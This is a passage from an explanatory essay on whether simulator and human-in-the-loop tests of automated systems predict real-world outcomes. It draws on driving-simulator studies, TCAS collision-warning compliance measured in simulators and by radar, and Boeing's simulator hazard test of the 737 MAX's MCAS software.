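# Does human-in-the-loop evaluation of autonomous systems predict real mission performance?

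## What human-in-the-loop evaluation is and what validating it means

Human-in-the-loop evaluation means testing an automated system with real people who operate it, supervise it or respond to it, usually in a simulator or a controlled exercise. Developers of aircraft, cars, drones, missile batteries and robots use it because many of these machines still depend on a person to watch them, take over or make the final decision. Before the system enters service, developers use the test results to predict how it and its operators will perform.

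Suppose a company has developed a self-driving delivery van, with remote operators who watch through its cameras and take control when it goes wrong. Twenty-four operators each spend an afternoon at a replica of the control desk while a computer simulates the van, the streets and a dozen faults. Software logs how quickly each operator notices each fault and how many simulated collisions follow, and combines the two into a score out of 100. The average score is 91, above the company's pass mark of 85, so a manager sends the vans out onto the road.

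That may be a good decision, but the afternoon's work doesn't show that vans scoring 91 hit fewer things than vans scoring 80. Finding out requires comparing scores with mission outcomes, the events in real use that the test is meant to forecast, such as a collision avoided or a parcel delivered. The National Research Council's *Statistics, Testing, and Defense Acquisition* (1998), a review of American weapons testing, uses the term external validation for comparing a simulation's output with field observations. Face validity is a weaker standard, which requires only that the output agree with what experts already believed. It is not enough because the experts and the people who built the simulation may share the same wrong assumption.

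### What produces the score

An assessment tool is anything that turns such a test into a score or a forecast. For the van, it is the simulator, the dozen faults and the scoring rule together. Elsewhere it may be a questionnaire about workload (the demand a task puts on an operator), an algorithm that estimates workload from heart rate, or a computer model that stands in for the operator. The definition is broad because a problem in any of these parts can make the forecast wrong. For example, a flawless simulator will still give a bad forecast if it is loaded with the wrong dozen faults.

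Some tools score only the machine. Huang, Messina and Albus (2007), in *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework*, a project of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, score an unmanned system on three axes: how complex its mission is, how complex its environment is, and how far it can work without human help. They explain the need for all three with the example of a washing machine, which runs a whole cycle untouched, yet nobody would call it very autonomous because its job and surroundings are so simple. The score on each axis is a weighted average of finer measurements, such as the percentage of the mission that the machine's own processors plan and carry out.

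Huang and colleagues write that how to measure the abilities that make a machine independent of people "remains an open issue". They also postulate that risk rises with the gap between the capability a mission requires and the capability the machine has, a sensible guess that would itself need validation. How well people do their remaining part of the work is a separate question from how little the machine needs them.

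A test of how well a human-machine team performs needs people in it. Sparrow, Tate and colleagues (2018) argue in *Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems* that the team's performance is sensitive to the details of how and when the human and machine interact. Their paper, from the Institute for Defense Analyses, a US non-profit that advises the government, found no theory for designing those interactions, so developers have to experiment early with actual operators or close surrogates.

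### From a score to a mission outcome

The van's manager has made an argument in several steps, probably without spelling it out:

1. Twenty-four operators scored well in the simulator.
2. So the same twenty-four would do well with a real van on a real street.
3. So would the other people whom the company will hire for the job.
4. So the vans will deliver their parcels and not hit anyone.

Each "so" can fail on its own.

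People may behave differently in a simulator than at work. An operator who knows that a simulator session will include a dozen system faults watches for them, but on the job she may go weeks without seeing one. In *Driver performance under simulated and actual driving conditions*, Groeger and Murphy tested whether simulator results predict performance on the road, in ordinary driving without automation. Thirty experienced drivers each drove two simulators and a half-hour route on real roads, where a professional assessor recorded their driving faults under the rules of the Irish driving test. Drivers who did well in one simulator tended to do well in the other, with a correlation of 0.63, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is none. The correlations between simulator scores and faults on the road were 0.05 and 0.11. Eleven of the thirty drivers committed at least one fault dangerous enough to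 fail the test outright, and neither simulator's scores distinguished them from the rest.

With only thirty people, a true correlation of about 0.4 could still produce figures like these by chance. An examiner's tally of faults may also be the wrong thing to forecast. But the study does show that results from two simulators can agree with each other without either set matching performance on the road.

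The same step succeeded in a study of physiotherapy candidates. *Simulation-based clinical assessment identifies threshold competence to practise physiotherapy in Australia* compares candidates' results in a simulated assessment and in a real one in hospital. The scores correlated at 0.506, and candidates who passed the simulation had about eight times the odds of passing the real assessment (with a wide margin of error, from 2.6 to 24 times). Assessors used the same marking form in both settings, which may explain part of the success. Groeger and Murphy conclude from their own result that validity can be found only when the situations and measures closely resemble each other. The physiotherapy result is consistent with that, but two studies from different professions are not enough to establish it.

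Operator sampling refers to how a test's organisers choose its operators and how well those people represent the system's eventual users. If the company's twenty-four operators were its own engineers, their scores may be a poor guide to how new recruits will perform on a night shift. The National Research Council gives figures for the launch unit of the Javelin, an American anti-tank missile. In one laboratory test, with no soldiers handling the equipment, the unit averaged 482 hours between failures serious enough to count against a mission. The average was 78 hours in one test with limited handling by troops, 50 in another, and 32 with typical troops.

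Soldiers cannot account for all of that drop, since an earlier laboratory test had given only 63 hours and the tests differed in other ways too. The figures also measure breakdowns, not decisions. Still, the worst result came from the test whose users were most like the eventual users, and the developers would not have seen it in the laboratory.

Good behaviour by operators may also fail to produce good outcomes. The van's operator can react half a second sooner and still hit a cyclist because the video link lagged, and quick reactions prevent few collisions if most real ones come from faults that no operator can see. Medicine offers a comparison, though it concerns training rather than testing. *Progress in educational theory and translational implementation of simulation-based education*, a review of simulation for health workers, finds little firm evidence linking such training to patient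 outcomes. The studies are small, mostly at single sites, and follow patients only briefly. Team simulation in obstetrics is associated with fewer injuries to the nerves of babies' arms, but the findings are not consistently statistically significant.

Each step from simulator score to field behaviour to outcome weakens the prediction. Suppose simulator scores correlate at 0.5 with behaviour in the field, about the same as in the physiotherapy study, and behaviour in the field correlates at 0.5 with outcomes. If scores have no other connection with outcomes, the correlation between score and outcome is 0.25, and scores account for about 6 per cent of the variation in outcomes.

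### Predictive, relative and absolute validity

The manager needs predictive validity, which is how well test scores forecast mission outcomes. Because outcomes are hard to obtain, researchers often compare behaviour in the simulator with the same behaviour in the field instead. A test has absolute validity if it gives the same numbers as field measurements. It has relative validity if it ranks designs or conditions in the same order as field results, even if the numbers differ.

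Suppose the company tests three versions of the operator's screen and measures how long operators take on average to assume control after a fault. The figures are invented.

| Screen | Time in the simulator | Time in the field |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.4 seconds | 2.1 seconds |
| B | 1.9 seconds | 2.9 seconds |
| C | 2.3 seconds | 3.6 seconds |

A is fastest and C slowest in both columns, so the simulator has relative validity. Its times are all too short, so it lacks absolute validity. If the company only wants to choose a screen, it can trust the simulator and pick A. But if the van needs help within 2.5 seconds, all three screens are fast enough in the simulator, while only A is fast enough on average in the field. Even with A, some takeovers will come too late.

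Some researchers define relative validity more strictly. Groeger and Murphy require the size of an effect, as well as its direction, to correspond between the simulator and the field. In this example, the gap between A and C is 0.9 seconds in the simulator but 1.5 seconds in the field.

Robotics has a real example of the same pattern, though it involves no operators. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), Choromanski, Devin, Du and colleagues at Google DeepMind used a video-generating AI model as a simulator to test eight versions of the software that controls a two-armed robot. They also ran more than 1,600 trials on real robots. The simulator ranked the eight versions correctly, but its predicted success rates were too low. That is a safer mistake than the van company's, which was to expect operators to be quicker than they are, but it took the real trials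 to show that the predictions were too low rather than too high.

A simulator that ranks designs correctly may be useless for ranking people. The van company's simulator could identify the best screen but fail to show which operators will do badly with it. Relative validity is not guaranteed either. *Systematic review of driving simulator validation studies* covers 44 studies that compared simulated and on-road driving. About half found absolute or relative validity, and a third found neither.

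### Why a realistic simulator may forecast badly

The same *Systematic review of driving simulator validation studies* found that the relationship between a simulator's realism and its validation results "was not straightforward". This is partly because fidelity, the closeness of a test to real use, comes in several kinds.

*The continuum of simulator-based maritime training and education* defines physical fidelity as the degree to which a simulator replicates the appearance of the actual system. Functional fidelity concerns whether the simulator works and the task's events unfold as they would in service. Psychological fidelity concerns stress, stakes and expectation. StatPearls, a medical reference work, describes it as present when people respond emotionally to a simulation as if it were real. *A Framework for the Testing and Validation of Simulated Environments* observes that people who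 call a simulator "high fidelity" generally mean physical detail.

Even with an exact copy of the van's control desk, the test would mislead if the simulated van always failed in the same obvious way, or if the operators sat waiting for the next fault. Functional fidelity is also inherently limited, because engineers usually build a simulation before they have much experience of the system in use. The National Research Council warns that simulations therefore often miss failures that nobody anticipated.

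Groeger and Murphy's two driving simulators differed almost only in physical fidelity. One was a full-size car with a wide view and working mirrors, and the other was a desk with three screens and a plug-in steering wheel. The car was hardly better than the desk at predicting faults on the road. *Using clinical simulation to study how to improve quality and safety* mentions a simulator with far less physical fidelity, a chicken breast that instructors use to teach doctors how to reach a blood vessel using ultrasound. It looks nothing like a patient, but it behaves enough like one under ultrasound to be useful.

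A small flaw in how a simulator behaves can ruin its predictions. Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2020), in *Sim2Real Predictivity*, scanned a laboratory room and ran nine navigation programs both in a photorealistic simulation of it and on a real wheeled robot. Success in simulation correlated only weakly with success on the robot (0.18). The main reason was that the simulated robot could slide along a wall after hitting it, whereas the real one stopped. Programs had learned in simulation to cut corners by sliding. The correlation rose to 0.844 after the researchers tuned a few simulator settings to get the best agreement, so that figure probably overstates the simulator's predictive accuracy somewhat. They advise judging simulators primarily by how well they predict real performance, rather than by how realistic they look.

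Newer simulators that consist of AI-generated video have a similar weakness. *WorldArena* (Shang, Li and colleagues, 2026) scored 14 video models on picture and motion quality. The scores correlated at 0.825 with human viewers' ratings, but only at 0.360 with how useful the models were for planning a robot's actions, which the researchers measured in a conventional simulator.

### Why field evidence is scarce

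When no operator is involved, researchers can now compare predicted and real performance on a fairly large scale. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.983 between predicted and real success rates for six robot-control programs, each tested in the same 90 sessions. However, most results for robot agents that write their own code still come from simulation alone, according to *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026). Such comparisons are harder with an operator, who can't repeat a trial 90 times without getting bored or learning what comes next. The outcomes that matter most in service are also hard to observe for other reasons.

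Serious failures are rare. Sparrow and colleagues write that for systems containing explosives, the accepted chance of a catastrophic failure is typically below one in a million or one in ten million, which is too small to test feasibly. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that the chance is below one in a million would take about three million trials without a failure.

Systems also change. By the time the van company has collected two years of collision records, it has altered the software, the screens and the operators' instructions, so the records describe an earlier version of the system. Some systems keep learning after release, and Sparrow and colleagues point out that it is then difficult even to predict what states they might reach.

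Other outcomes go unpublished or unrecorded. Armed forces keep many engagement records secret, and companies may treat theirs as commercial property. An operator who catches a fault in time may carry on working without reporting it, so the records can include many collisions but few near misses.

The last problem is that the company puts a van on the road only if it passes, and better records would not fix this. If vans that scored 91 do well, that doesn't show that the test predicts performance, because vans that scored 70 are never put on the road and might have done just as well. The National Research Council describes an Air Force validation with a similar flaw. A simulation predicted which parts of a tank a new weapon would damage, and the evaluators checked whether the parts the weapon actually damaged had a high predicted probability of damage. They did not check the parts that survived,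 so a simulation that predicted damage to every part would have scored well.

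## Airliner collision warnings: pilots in simulators and pilots on radar

The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) warns airline pilots of a possible mid-air collision and instructs them to climb, descend or level off. Ground radars have recorded what aircraft did after hundreds of thousands of these instructions, and researchers have watched pilots respond to them in simulators. Pilots' responses look much better in the simulator studies than in the radar data, though some of the difference comes from how researchers defined a response.

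### How TCAS works

Most aircraft carry a transponder, a radio that answers radar signals with the aircraft's identity and usually its altitude. TCAS sends its own signals, tracks nearby aircraft from their replies and estimates how soon each will reach its closest point. It works independently of air traffic control as a backup. According to MIT Lincoln Laboratory (2018), the United States has required TCAS on airliners with more than 30 passenger seats since the end of 1993.

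The first alert from TCAS is a traffic advisory, which prompts the pilots to look for the other aircraft. If the danger persists, TCAS issues a resolution advisory, which is an instruction about vertical speed. "Climb" and "descend" each call for 1,500 feet per minute, "level off" calls for zero, and some advisories only forbid a change that would increase the danger. In the version that NASA tested in the 1980s, the traffic advisory came about 40 seconds before the aircraft would be closest, and the resolution advisory came at 20 to 25 seconds. After that, TCAS rechecks the situation every second and may strengthen, weaken or reverse the advisory.

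With so little time available, the designers had to assume how quickly pilots would react. They used a response model, a set of numbers that represents human behaviour in a safety calculation. The standard pilot waits five seconds after the first advisory, then accelerates the aircraft vertically at 0.25 g (a quarter of the acceleration due to gravity) until it reaches the required vertical speed. For later advisories in the same encounter, the delay is 2.5 seconds. *Pilot TCAS RA compliance tool*, a scoring aid, gives the acceleration for these later advisories as 0.25 g, or 0.35 g when the new advisory reverses direction or demands a faster climb or descent.

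An aircraft in level flight that receives a "descend" advisory must reach a descent rate of 1,500 feet per minute, or 25 feet per second. Accelerating at 0.25 g adds about 8 feet per second every second, so the change takes 3.1 seconds. With the five-second delay, the standard pilot reaches the required rate 8.1 seconds after the advisory.

Engineers have also used this imaginary pilot to judge whether TCAS works, by simulating huge numbers of encounters with no person in them and counting the near collisions. MIT Lincoln Laboratory ran more than eight million such simulations, based on real flight tracks, to evaluate version 7.1 of the software. That version was designed partly to stop pilots from responding the wrong way to the advisory "adjust vertical speed, adjust". A response model in which every pilot moves in the right direction could not have revealed that problem.

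### Crews in the simulator

As airlines prepared to install TCAS, NASA and the US Federal Aviation Administration tested it with sixteen professional three-person Boeing 727 crews. *Pilots' Use of a Traffic Alert and Collision-Avoidance System (TCAS II)* (Chappell, Billings and colleagues, 1989) reports the results. Each crew flew eight simulated legs between Californian airports in a ten-hour day. Four crews had no TCAS, while the other twelve had versions that gave varying amounts of information about surrounding traffic.

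The twelve crews received 57 advisories that called for a manoeuvre. They always moved the controls in the right direction, on average 1.9 seconds after the advisory. One response took seven seconds, and the rest took five or less. Aircraft came within both 200 feet vertically and 1,000 feet horizontally of each other four times in the 32 legs without TCAS, and never in the 96 legs with it.

The five-second delay looks generous on this evidence, but Chappell and colleagues warn that pilots may react more slowly in service, because those in the simulator "knew that TCAS was under investigation". The crews had also watched a training video the day before and taken a quiz, and the trainers reviewed it until every pilot could answer every question.

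Simulator crews also received advisories much more often than pilots do in service, about one per flight hour. *What's Going On Up There?* (Drozdowski and Michalski, 2020) reports one per 6,567 flight hours in European radar data from three decades later. At that rate, a pilot who flies 700 hours a year would receive one about every nine years. The simulator was therefore a reasonable test of whether crews could respond in time, but not of whether they would do so after years without an advisory.

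Even these well-prepared crews did not always follow instructions. The trainers had told them not to manoeuvre based on the traffic display alone, but seven of the eight crews with that display did. Crews also changed altitude after nine of the 19 advisories that required no manoeuvre.

A later experiment gave pilots more reason to disagree with TCAS. Pritchett and Fleming (2013), in *Pilot compliance to TCAS resolution advisories*, had airline pilots fly simulated arrivals in busy traffic at Dallas-Fort Worth, directed by an air traffic controller, and urged them to use their best judgement. Pilots complied fully in only 68 per cent of runs, but on average they complied for 96.6 per cent of an advisory's duration.

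The 96.6 and 68 per cent figures are compatible. If full compliance means compliance from start to finish, the other 32 per cent of runs account for all of the missing 3.4 per cent, so pilots in those runs were out of compliance for about 11 per cent of the advisory on average. Most of them may have lapsed briefly, or a few may have ignored the whole advisory while the rest complied almost throughout. Quoting only the 96.6 per cent figure would make the system look better than quoting only the 68 per cent figure, though both come from the same experiment.

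### What radar recorded

When TCAS issues a resolution advisory, the aircraft's transponder can send a record of it to ground radars. A network of 22 American radars, nearly all of them around large airports, has recorded more than 700,000 encounters since 2008. Londner and Moss (2017), in *A Bayesian Network Model of Pilot Response to TCAS Resolution Advisories*, analysed 80,955 encounters in which the first advisory was to climb or descend. Pilots responded in 56 per cent of them. An earlier American study, which they cite, found response rates of 41 per cent for climb advisories and 59 per cent for descend advisories.

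Pilots' response rate depended heavily on what the aircraft was already doing. When an advisory told pilots to reverse vertical direction, for example to climb while they were descending, only 29 per cent responded. For reversals during approaches to parallel runways, the rate was 7 per cent. Climbing then means abandoning the landing, often because of an aircraft on the neighbouring approach that the pilots can clearly see.

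Parallel approaches also provide the closest match between simulator and radar results. Londner and Moss's fuller account of the same research, *Bayesian Network Model of Pilot Response to Collision Avoidance System Resolution Advisories*, reports a response rate of 45 per cent for all advisories on such approaches and cites an earlier simulator study that found 40 per cent. So pilots do ignore advisories in simulators, at least when they have the same reason to do so as in real flight.

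Drozdowski and Michalski examined a year of European radar data for EUROCONTROL, which coordinates European air traffic. The data covered over nine million flight hours and contained 1,373 advisories. Of those that lasted long enough to assess, pilots had followed 38 per cent after eight seconds and 55 per cent after twelve. At eight seconds, 34 per cent of aircraft appeared to be going the opposite way.

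The next edition of the research scored the same pilot behaviour differently and found far fewer opposite responses, so that last figure should not be read as a third of pilots turning towards danger. Michalski and Drozdowski (2022), in *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection*, removed some duplicate records, which left 1,176 advisories of at least eight seconds, and added a second scoring method. Under that method, pilots had followed 55 per cent of the advisories at eight seconds and 54 per cent at twelve, and had gone the opposite way in 1 per cent at eight seconds.

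### What counts as complying

The original European method, Method A, looks at an aircraft's vertical speed eight seconds after the advisory, whatever it was doing beforehand. Michalski and Drozdowski point out that a pilot who behaves exactly as the TCAS designers assumed can fail this test, because 8.1 seconds is just too late. (Radar delays may give some pilots a little extra time, since the clock starts when the radar receives the message, which can be up to three seconds after the advisory.)

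Level-off advisories cause a bigger problem. Suppose a pilot who is climbing fast is told to level off and has halved the rate of climb after eight seconds. Method A classes the response as opposite because the aircraft is still climbing. Method B checks whether the vertical speed has changed as much as it would have with the standard pilot. It classes a response as opposite only if the change was in the wrong direction, and allows 300 feet per minute for radar error.

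In the American test, Londner and Moss counted a pilot as having responded if the aircraft reached 400 feet per minute in the right direction within 15 seconds, although the advisory calls for 1,500. A pilot who climbs at 500 feet per minute after a "climb" advisory therefore passes the American test but would count as responding too weakly in Europe. An aircraft already descending at 600 feet per minute can pass after a "descend" advisory by continuing at the same rate. That probably explains why the response rate was 99.98 per cent in one group of aircraft that were already descending when told to descend.

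| Study | Setting | What counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chappell and colleagues | Simulator | Controls moved within 5 seconds | 56 of 57 advisories |
| Pritchett and Fleming | Simulator | Full compliance in a run | 68% |
| Londner and Moss | US radar | 400 feet per minute in the right direction within 15 seconds | 56% |
| Michalski and Drozdowski, Method A | European radar | Required vertical speed at 8 seconds | 38% |
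| Michalski and Drozdowski, Method A | European radar | Required vertical speed at 12 seconds | 55% |
| Michalski and Drozdowski, Method B | European radar | Enough change in vertical speed at 8 seconds | 55% |

These percentages cannot be compared directly, but the differences in definition don't explain the gap between the 1980s simulator and the radar data. Chappell and colleagues' crews took an average of 4.7 seconds to reach 1,500 feet per minute after a climb advisory and 6.2 seconds after a descend advisory. Pilots who performed like that in service would easily pass the American test, the most lenient of the radar tests, yet 44 per cent of real responses failed it. Pilots in service either behave differently or face different situations, and probably both.

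Pritchett and Fleming's 68 per cent is much nearer to the radar figures. However, they measured compliance differently and studied arrivals at one busy airport, so the similarity may be a coincidence rather than a result of their realistic traffic and their request that pilots use their own judgement.

Flight recorders would give a more precise answer than radar. *Assessment of Pilot Compliance with TCAS RA Using Radar Data*, a summary revised in March 2025 on the aviation safety site SKYbrary, still gives the same European figures and says researchers may need airborne data to decide which scoring method is better. Airlines have this data but generally don't share it, for logistical, commercial and legal reasons. IATA, the airlines' trade association, planned to add Method B measures to its shared flight-data dashboard in 2025, which should at least let participating airlines use a common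 definition.

### Were the ignored advisories necessary?

Pilots have good reasons for disobeying some advisories. Londner and Moss cite an analysis in which 51 per cent of American advisories went to aircraft already safely separated by 500 feet in altitude, the normal distance between some kinds of traffic. Another 12 per cent went to aircraft approaching parallel runways. American rules also allow crews to decline an advisory if they have definitely seen the other aircraft and can stay clear of it, or if they believe obeying would be dangerous.

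Level-off advisories, about two-thirds of the European total, often occur when an aircraft climbs quickly towards the altitude its controller assigned, 1,000 feet below another aircraft. TCAS projects the climb and predicts a conflict because it has no information that the pilot intends to level off. Olszta and Olson (2011) report in *Characterization and Analysis of Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance Resolution Advisories* that some aviation organisations wanted fewer of the advisories that seemed unnecessary.

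Radar cannot show whether a pilot had seen the other aircraft, and a pilot who had seen it may have been right to carry on. So a response rate of 56 per cent doesn't mean that 44 per cent of dangerous encounters went unresolved.

The reply doesn't account for all the non-compliance, however. If visual contact were the main reason, pilots should comply better at high altitude, where aircraft close faster and are harder to spot. Michalski and Drozdowski found no such improvement. Above about 29,000 feet, pilots had correctly followed only 13 of 44 climb and descend advisories after twelve seconds. Pilots also failed to follow more than half of the roughly thirty advisories that strengthened or reversed an earlier one. That sample is small, but these advisories are issued when the first manoeuvre is not working, so they are hard to dismiss as false alarms.

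The most useful evidence is the mission outcome, which here is how far apart the aircraft were when they passed. Michalski and Drozdowski looked at encounters in which aircraft passed within 1,000 feet vertically and one nautical mile horizontally. After a "descend" advisory, the average vertical gap was 407 feet when pilots followed it, 295 feet when they responded too weakly and 60 feet when they went the opposite way. Those averages come from only four, twelve and two cases, respectively. After level-off advisories in climbing aircraft, the average gap was smaller when pilots followed the advisory (615 feet) than when Method A classed their response as opposite (872 feet).

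Obeying a level-off advisory surely doesn't make a collision more likely. Many of those aircraft were going to level off anyway, and Method A's definition of "opposite" includes pilots who were already slowing their climb. But the reversal shows that a compliance score is a poor measure of safety when it mixes urgent advisories with unnecessary ones.

### Why an average response rate understates risk

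The standard response model assumes that pilots obey every warning perfectly. It would be better to assume that they respond 56 per cent of the time, the rate seen in radar data, but the model would still be inaccurate if pilots respond least often in the encounters where responding matters most.

In an invented example, mild and dangerous encounters are equally common. Without TCAS, 2 per cent of the mild encounters and 10 per cent of the dangerous ones would end in a collision. Pilots respond in 90 per cent of the mild encounters and 40 per cent of the dangerous ones, and a response removes 90 per cent of the collision risk.

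| | Mild encounter | Dangerous encounter | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk without TCAS | 2% | 10% | 6% |
| Response rate | 90% | 40% | 65% |
| Remaining risk, using the average response rate | 0.83% | 4.15% | 2.49% |
| Remaining risk, using each encounter's own rate | 0.38% | 6.40% | 3.39% |

With the average response rate applied to every encounter, TCAS appears to leave 2.49 out of 6, or 41.5 per cent, of the original risk. It actually leaves 3.39 out of 6, or 56.5 per cent. The average response rate is correct in both calculations, but the averaged model assumes too many responses in the dangerous encounters and too few in encounters where responses would prevent fewer collisions.

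The averaged model leaves out the covariance between risk and response, which measures how far they rise and fall together. Here the covariance is minus 1 percentage point. Multiplying its size by the 90 per cent of risk that a response removes, then dividing by the average unaided risk of 6 per cent, gives the missing 15 percentage points. The averaged model would be right if response and risk were unrelated, and would overstate the remaining risk if pilots responded more often in dangerous encounters.

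Londner and Moss tested whether this matters for TCAS. They first used the radar data to build a table of response probabilities, a simple kind of learned operator model. It depends on five things: whether the advisory reverses the aircraft's direction, whether the aircraft is approaching a parallel runway, whether the advisory is to climb or descend, how far away the other aircraft is, and the current vertical speed. Then they ran almost four million simulated encounters with four different response models:

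| Response model | First manoeuvre advisory is climb or descend | Other advisories |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect obedience | 100% | 100% |
| One average for everything | 86% | 86% |
| Separate average for climb and descend | 66% | 100% |
| Table of individual probabilities | Varies, averaging 66% | 100% |

They measured the chance of a near collision, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The risk ratio is the chance with TCAS divided by the chance without it, so a lower ratio means TCAS reduces the risk more. The ratio rose with each model, from the one that assumed perfect obedience to the one that used individual probabilities.

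Pilots respond equally often in the last two models, so comparing them isolates the averaging error. In their fuller paper, Londner and Moss made this comparison using only encounters that began with a climb or descend advisory. Those were about a fifth of encounters but accounted for 88 per cent of the near-collision risk without TCAS. Using individual probabilities raised the risk ratio by 21 per cent when both aircraft had TCAS, and by 11 per cent when only one did. As in the invented example, pilots tended to respond less often where a response would have reduced the risk more.

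The size of that effect is open to a serious objection, because Londner and Moss took response rates from real encounters on radar, few of which would have ended in a near collision, and applied them to dangerous ones. Some of their lowest rates came from routine procedures in which pilots could probably see the other aircraft, whereas the corresponding simulated aircraft were typically flying level and straight at each other. Real pilots might well respond more often in that situation, which would make 21 per cent too high. Londner and Moss acknowledge the mismatch, but removing it would require records of many more dangerous encounters.

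Their model uses radar data to correct the old assumption about whether pilots respond, but it keeps the old assumptions about how they respond. Every simulated pilot who obeys still waits five seconds and accelerates at 0.25 g, because the radars took a reading only every 4.6 seconds and couldn't measure reaction times accurately.

Even so, the averaging problem can affect engineers' choice of design. Sometimes TCAS could tell a pilot either to climb or to descend. If the climb produces slightly more separation, a model with a fixed response rate will rate it as safer. But if pilots are much more likely to obey an instruction to descend, the descent is safer. An averaged response model can therefore rank two versions of the software in the wrong order, and so lack relative as well as absolute validity.

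### Letting the autopilot respond

If pilots don't reliably follow advisories, one solution is to have the autopilot follow them. With some newer TCAS installations, the autopilot can fly the manoeuvre if it is on, and the pilot can disconnect it at any time.

In Pritchett and Fleming's simulator, this function raised the share of runs with full compliance. But it greatly reduced compliance with crossing climbs, advisories that take an aircraft up through the other aircraft's altitude. Pritchett (2014), in *Can we automate compliance to Collision Avoidance resolution advisories?*, reports that pilots in an earlier study let the autopilot fly the manoeuvre in 83 per cent of runs. When they disconnected it, the advisory was generally confusing and the controller was giving them a conflicting instruction.

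The automatic manoeuvre also created work for pilots afterwards. They had trouble remembering their earlier autopilot settings, and the manoeuvre had in effect erased the speed or altitude the controller had assigned. *Attempting to automate compliance to aircraft collision avoidance advisories (2016)*, another simulator study, found that the autopilot's settings after the manoeuvre might not be suitable for returning to the controller's instructions.

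Training may help when TCAS and air traffic control give pilots conflicting information. In *Training pilots for collision avoidance within a realistic operating context*, pilots practised such conflicts in a simulator and afterwards complied with advisories more often when conflicts arose. The improvement may not last for the years that may pass before a pilot receives a real advisory.

The 2016 study found that automation improved compliance overall, but that pilots disconnected it in some of the situations where they had historically failed to fly the manoeuvre by hand. The overall improvement is therefore a poor guide to the gain in safety. If automation raised the response rate in the invented mild encounters from 90 to 100 per cent and left the rate in the dangerous ones at 40 per cent, the average response rate would rise from 65 to 70 per cent. The averaged model would show the remaining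 risk falling from 41.5 to 37 per cent of the original, but the true figure would fall only from 56.5 to 55 per cent.

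## Boeing 737 MAX: simulator tests that left out the alarms

The field evidence for the Boeing 737 MAX consists of three flights in 2018 and 2019, whereas radars have recorded enough collision warnings to measure how often pilots obey them. On all three flights, flight-control software called MCAS wrongly pushed the nose down. Two of them crashed, killing 346 people. Boeing had tested that hazard with pilots in a simulator and concluded that crews would cope. The simulator reproduced the nose-down push without the alarms that accompanied it in flight.

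### What MCAS did

Boeing found while designing the MAX that its engines, which were larger than those on earlier 737s, tended to pitch the nose up when the aircraft was already at a high angle of attack. This is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, and if it gets too high, the wing stalls and loses lift. MCAS, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, compensated by tilting the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, to bring the nose down. It worked only when the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps retracted, and a high reading from either of the two angle-of-attack sensors could start it. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with trim switches on the control wheel, but if the reading was still high five seconds later, MCAS moved the stabilizer again. Normally the reading would fall as the nose came down, and MCAS would return the stabilizer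 to its original position. But if the sensor was stuck at a high reading, MCAS pushed the nose down again after every correction.

### Boeing's hazard test

After the crashes, the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reviewed the parts of Boeing's safety analysis that dealt with MCAS and reported its findings in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019).

The simulator test was part of a functional hazard assessment, in which a manufacturer lists the ways a function can go wrong and rates the severity of each as minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic. One hazard was MCAS operating without cause and moving the stabilizer as far as it could. Boeing reproduced this in an engineering flight simulator by moving the stabilizer at the same rate, and for the same length of time, as MCAS would have. The control column became heavier, the trim wheel turned and the nose dropped.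 Pilots assessed how serious this was, and Boeing rated the hazard as major. That rating is for failures that should be rare and might reduce control of the aircraft or add to the crew's workload.

In March 2016 Boeing decided to revise MCAS to improve the aircraft's behaviour near a stall at low speeds. Pilots repeated the assessment in a motion simulator, and the rating stayed the same.

Boeing told the NTSB that it had made four assumptions about pilots:

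- They will readily recognise a movement they did not command, and can counteract it by moving the controls in the normal way, without a special procedure.
- Counteracting it will not take exceptional skill or strength.
- They will act immediately to relieve any extra force on the controls, by re-trimming or by changing the aircraft's configuration or flight conditions.
- They will follow the emergency procedures they have memorised.

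The relevant procedure is for a runaway stabilizer. Pilots hold the column firmly, disconnect the autopilot and autothrottle if they are on, flip two cutout switches that disconnect electric trim from the stabilizer's motor, and then trim by hand.

Boeing used these assumptions on all its aircraft models, and they were consistent with the regulations and guidance of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). They had the pilot reacting immediately, whereas even the collision-warning simulations allow the pilot five seconds to react.

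The rating affected how safe the design had to be. According to the FAA's *AC 25.1309-1B*, the current guidance on safety assessments, a major failure must be "remote". A catastrophic one must have a probability of no more than around one in a billion per flight hour and must not result from a single failure. One faulty sensor could set off MCAS, so Boeing would have found the design much harder to justify if it had concluded that ordinary crews might lose control of the aircraft.

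### What the simulator left out

Boeing told the NTSB that the test focused on how pilots responded to an unintended MCAS activation, whatever its cause. So the engineers moved the stabilizer directly and did not simulate a faulty sensor.

In flight, a false angle-of-attack reading also sets off the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall. It distorts the airspeed and altitude readings on one side of the cockpit too, which triggers alerts that the captain's and first officer's instruments disagree. The simulator tests reproduced none of these effects, and the stabilizer safety assessment that the NTSB reviewed did not cover them.

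The stabilizer pushes the nose down just as hard whether a sensor, a wire or a software error set it moving, so ignoring the cause is a sensible way to assess the machine. But the cause affects what else happens in the cockpit, and therefore how the crew responds. Pilots in the simulator had a single problem that pointed to a single procedure, while pilots in flight had to deal with a stall warning and two sets of instruments that disagreed as the nose kept dropping.

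This was a failure of functional fidelity, because events in the simulator did not unfold as they would in service. Better physical fidelity would not have fixed it. The 2016 assessment used a motion simulator, which is more lifelike than a fixed one, and produced the same rating.

### What the three crews did

The first crew were flying a Lion Air 737 MAX in Indonesia in October 2018. The left sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the right one, and the captain's stick shaker started during take-off and continued for the whole flight. Once the flaps were up, MCAS moved the stabilizer nose-down for ten seconds, and the crew trimmed against it. This happened several times before they noticed that the aircraft was trimming itself. The captain used the cutout switches to turn off the electric trim, turned it back on, saw the problem return almost immediately and turned it off again. The crew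 worked through three checklists, for unreliable airspeed, disagreeing altitudes and a runaway stabilizer, and trimmed by hand for the rest of the flight.

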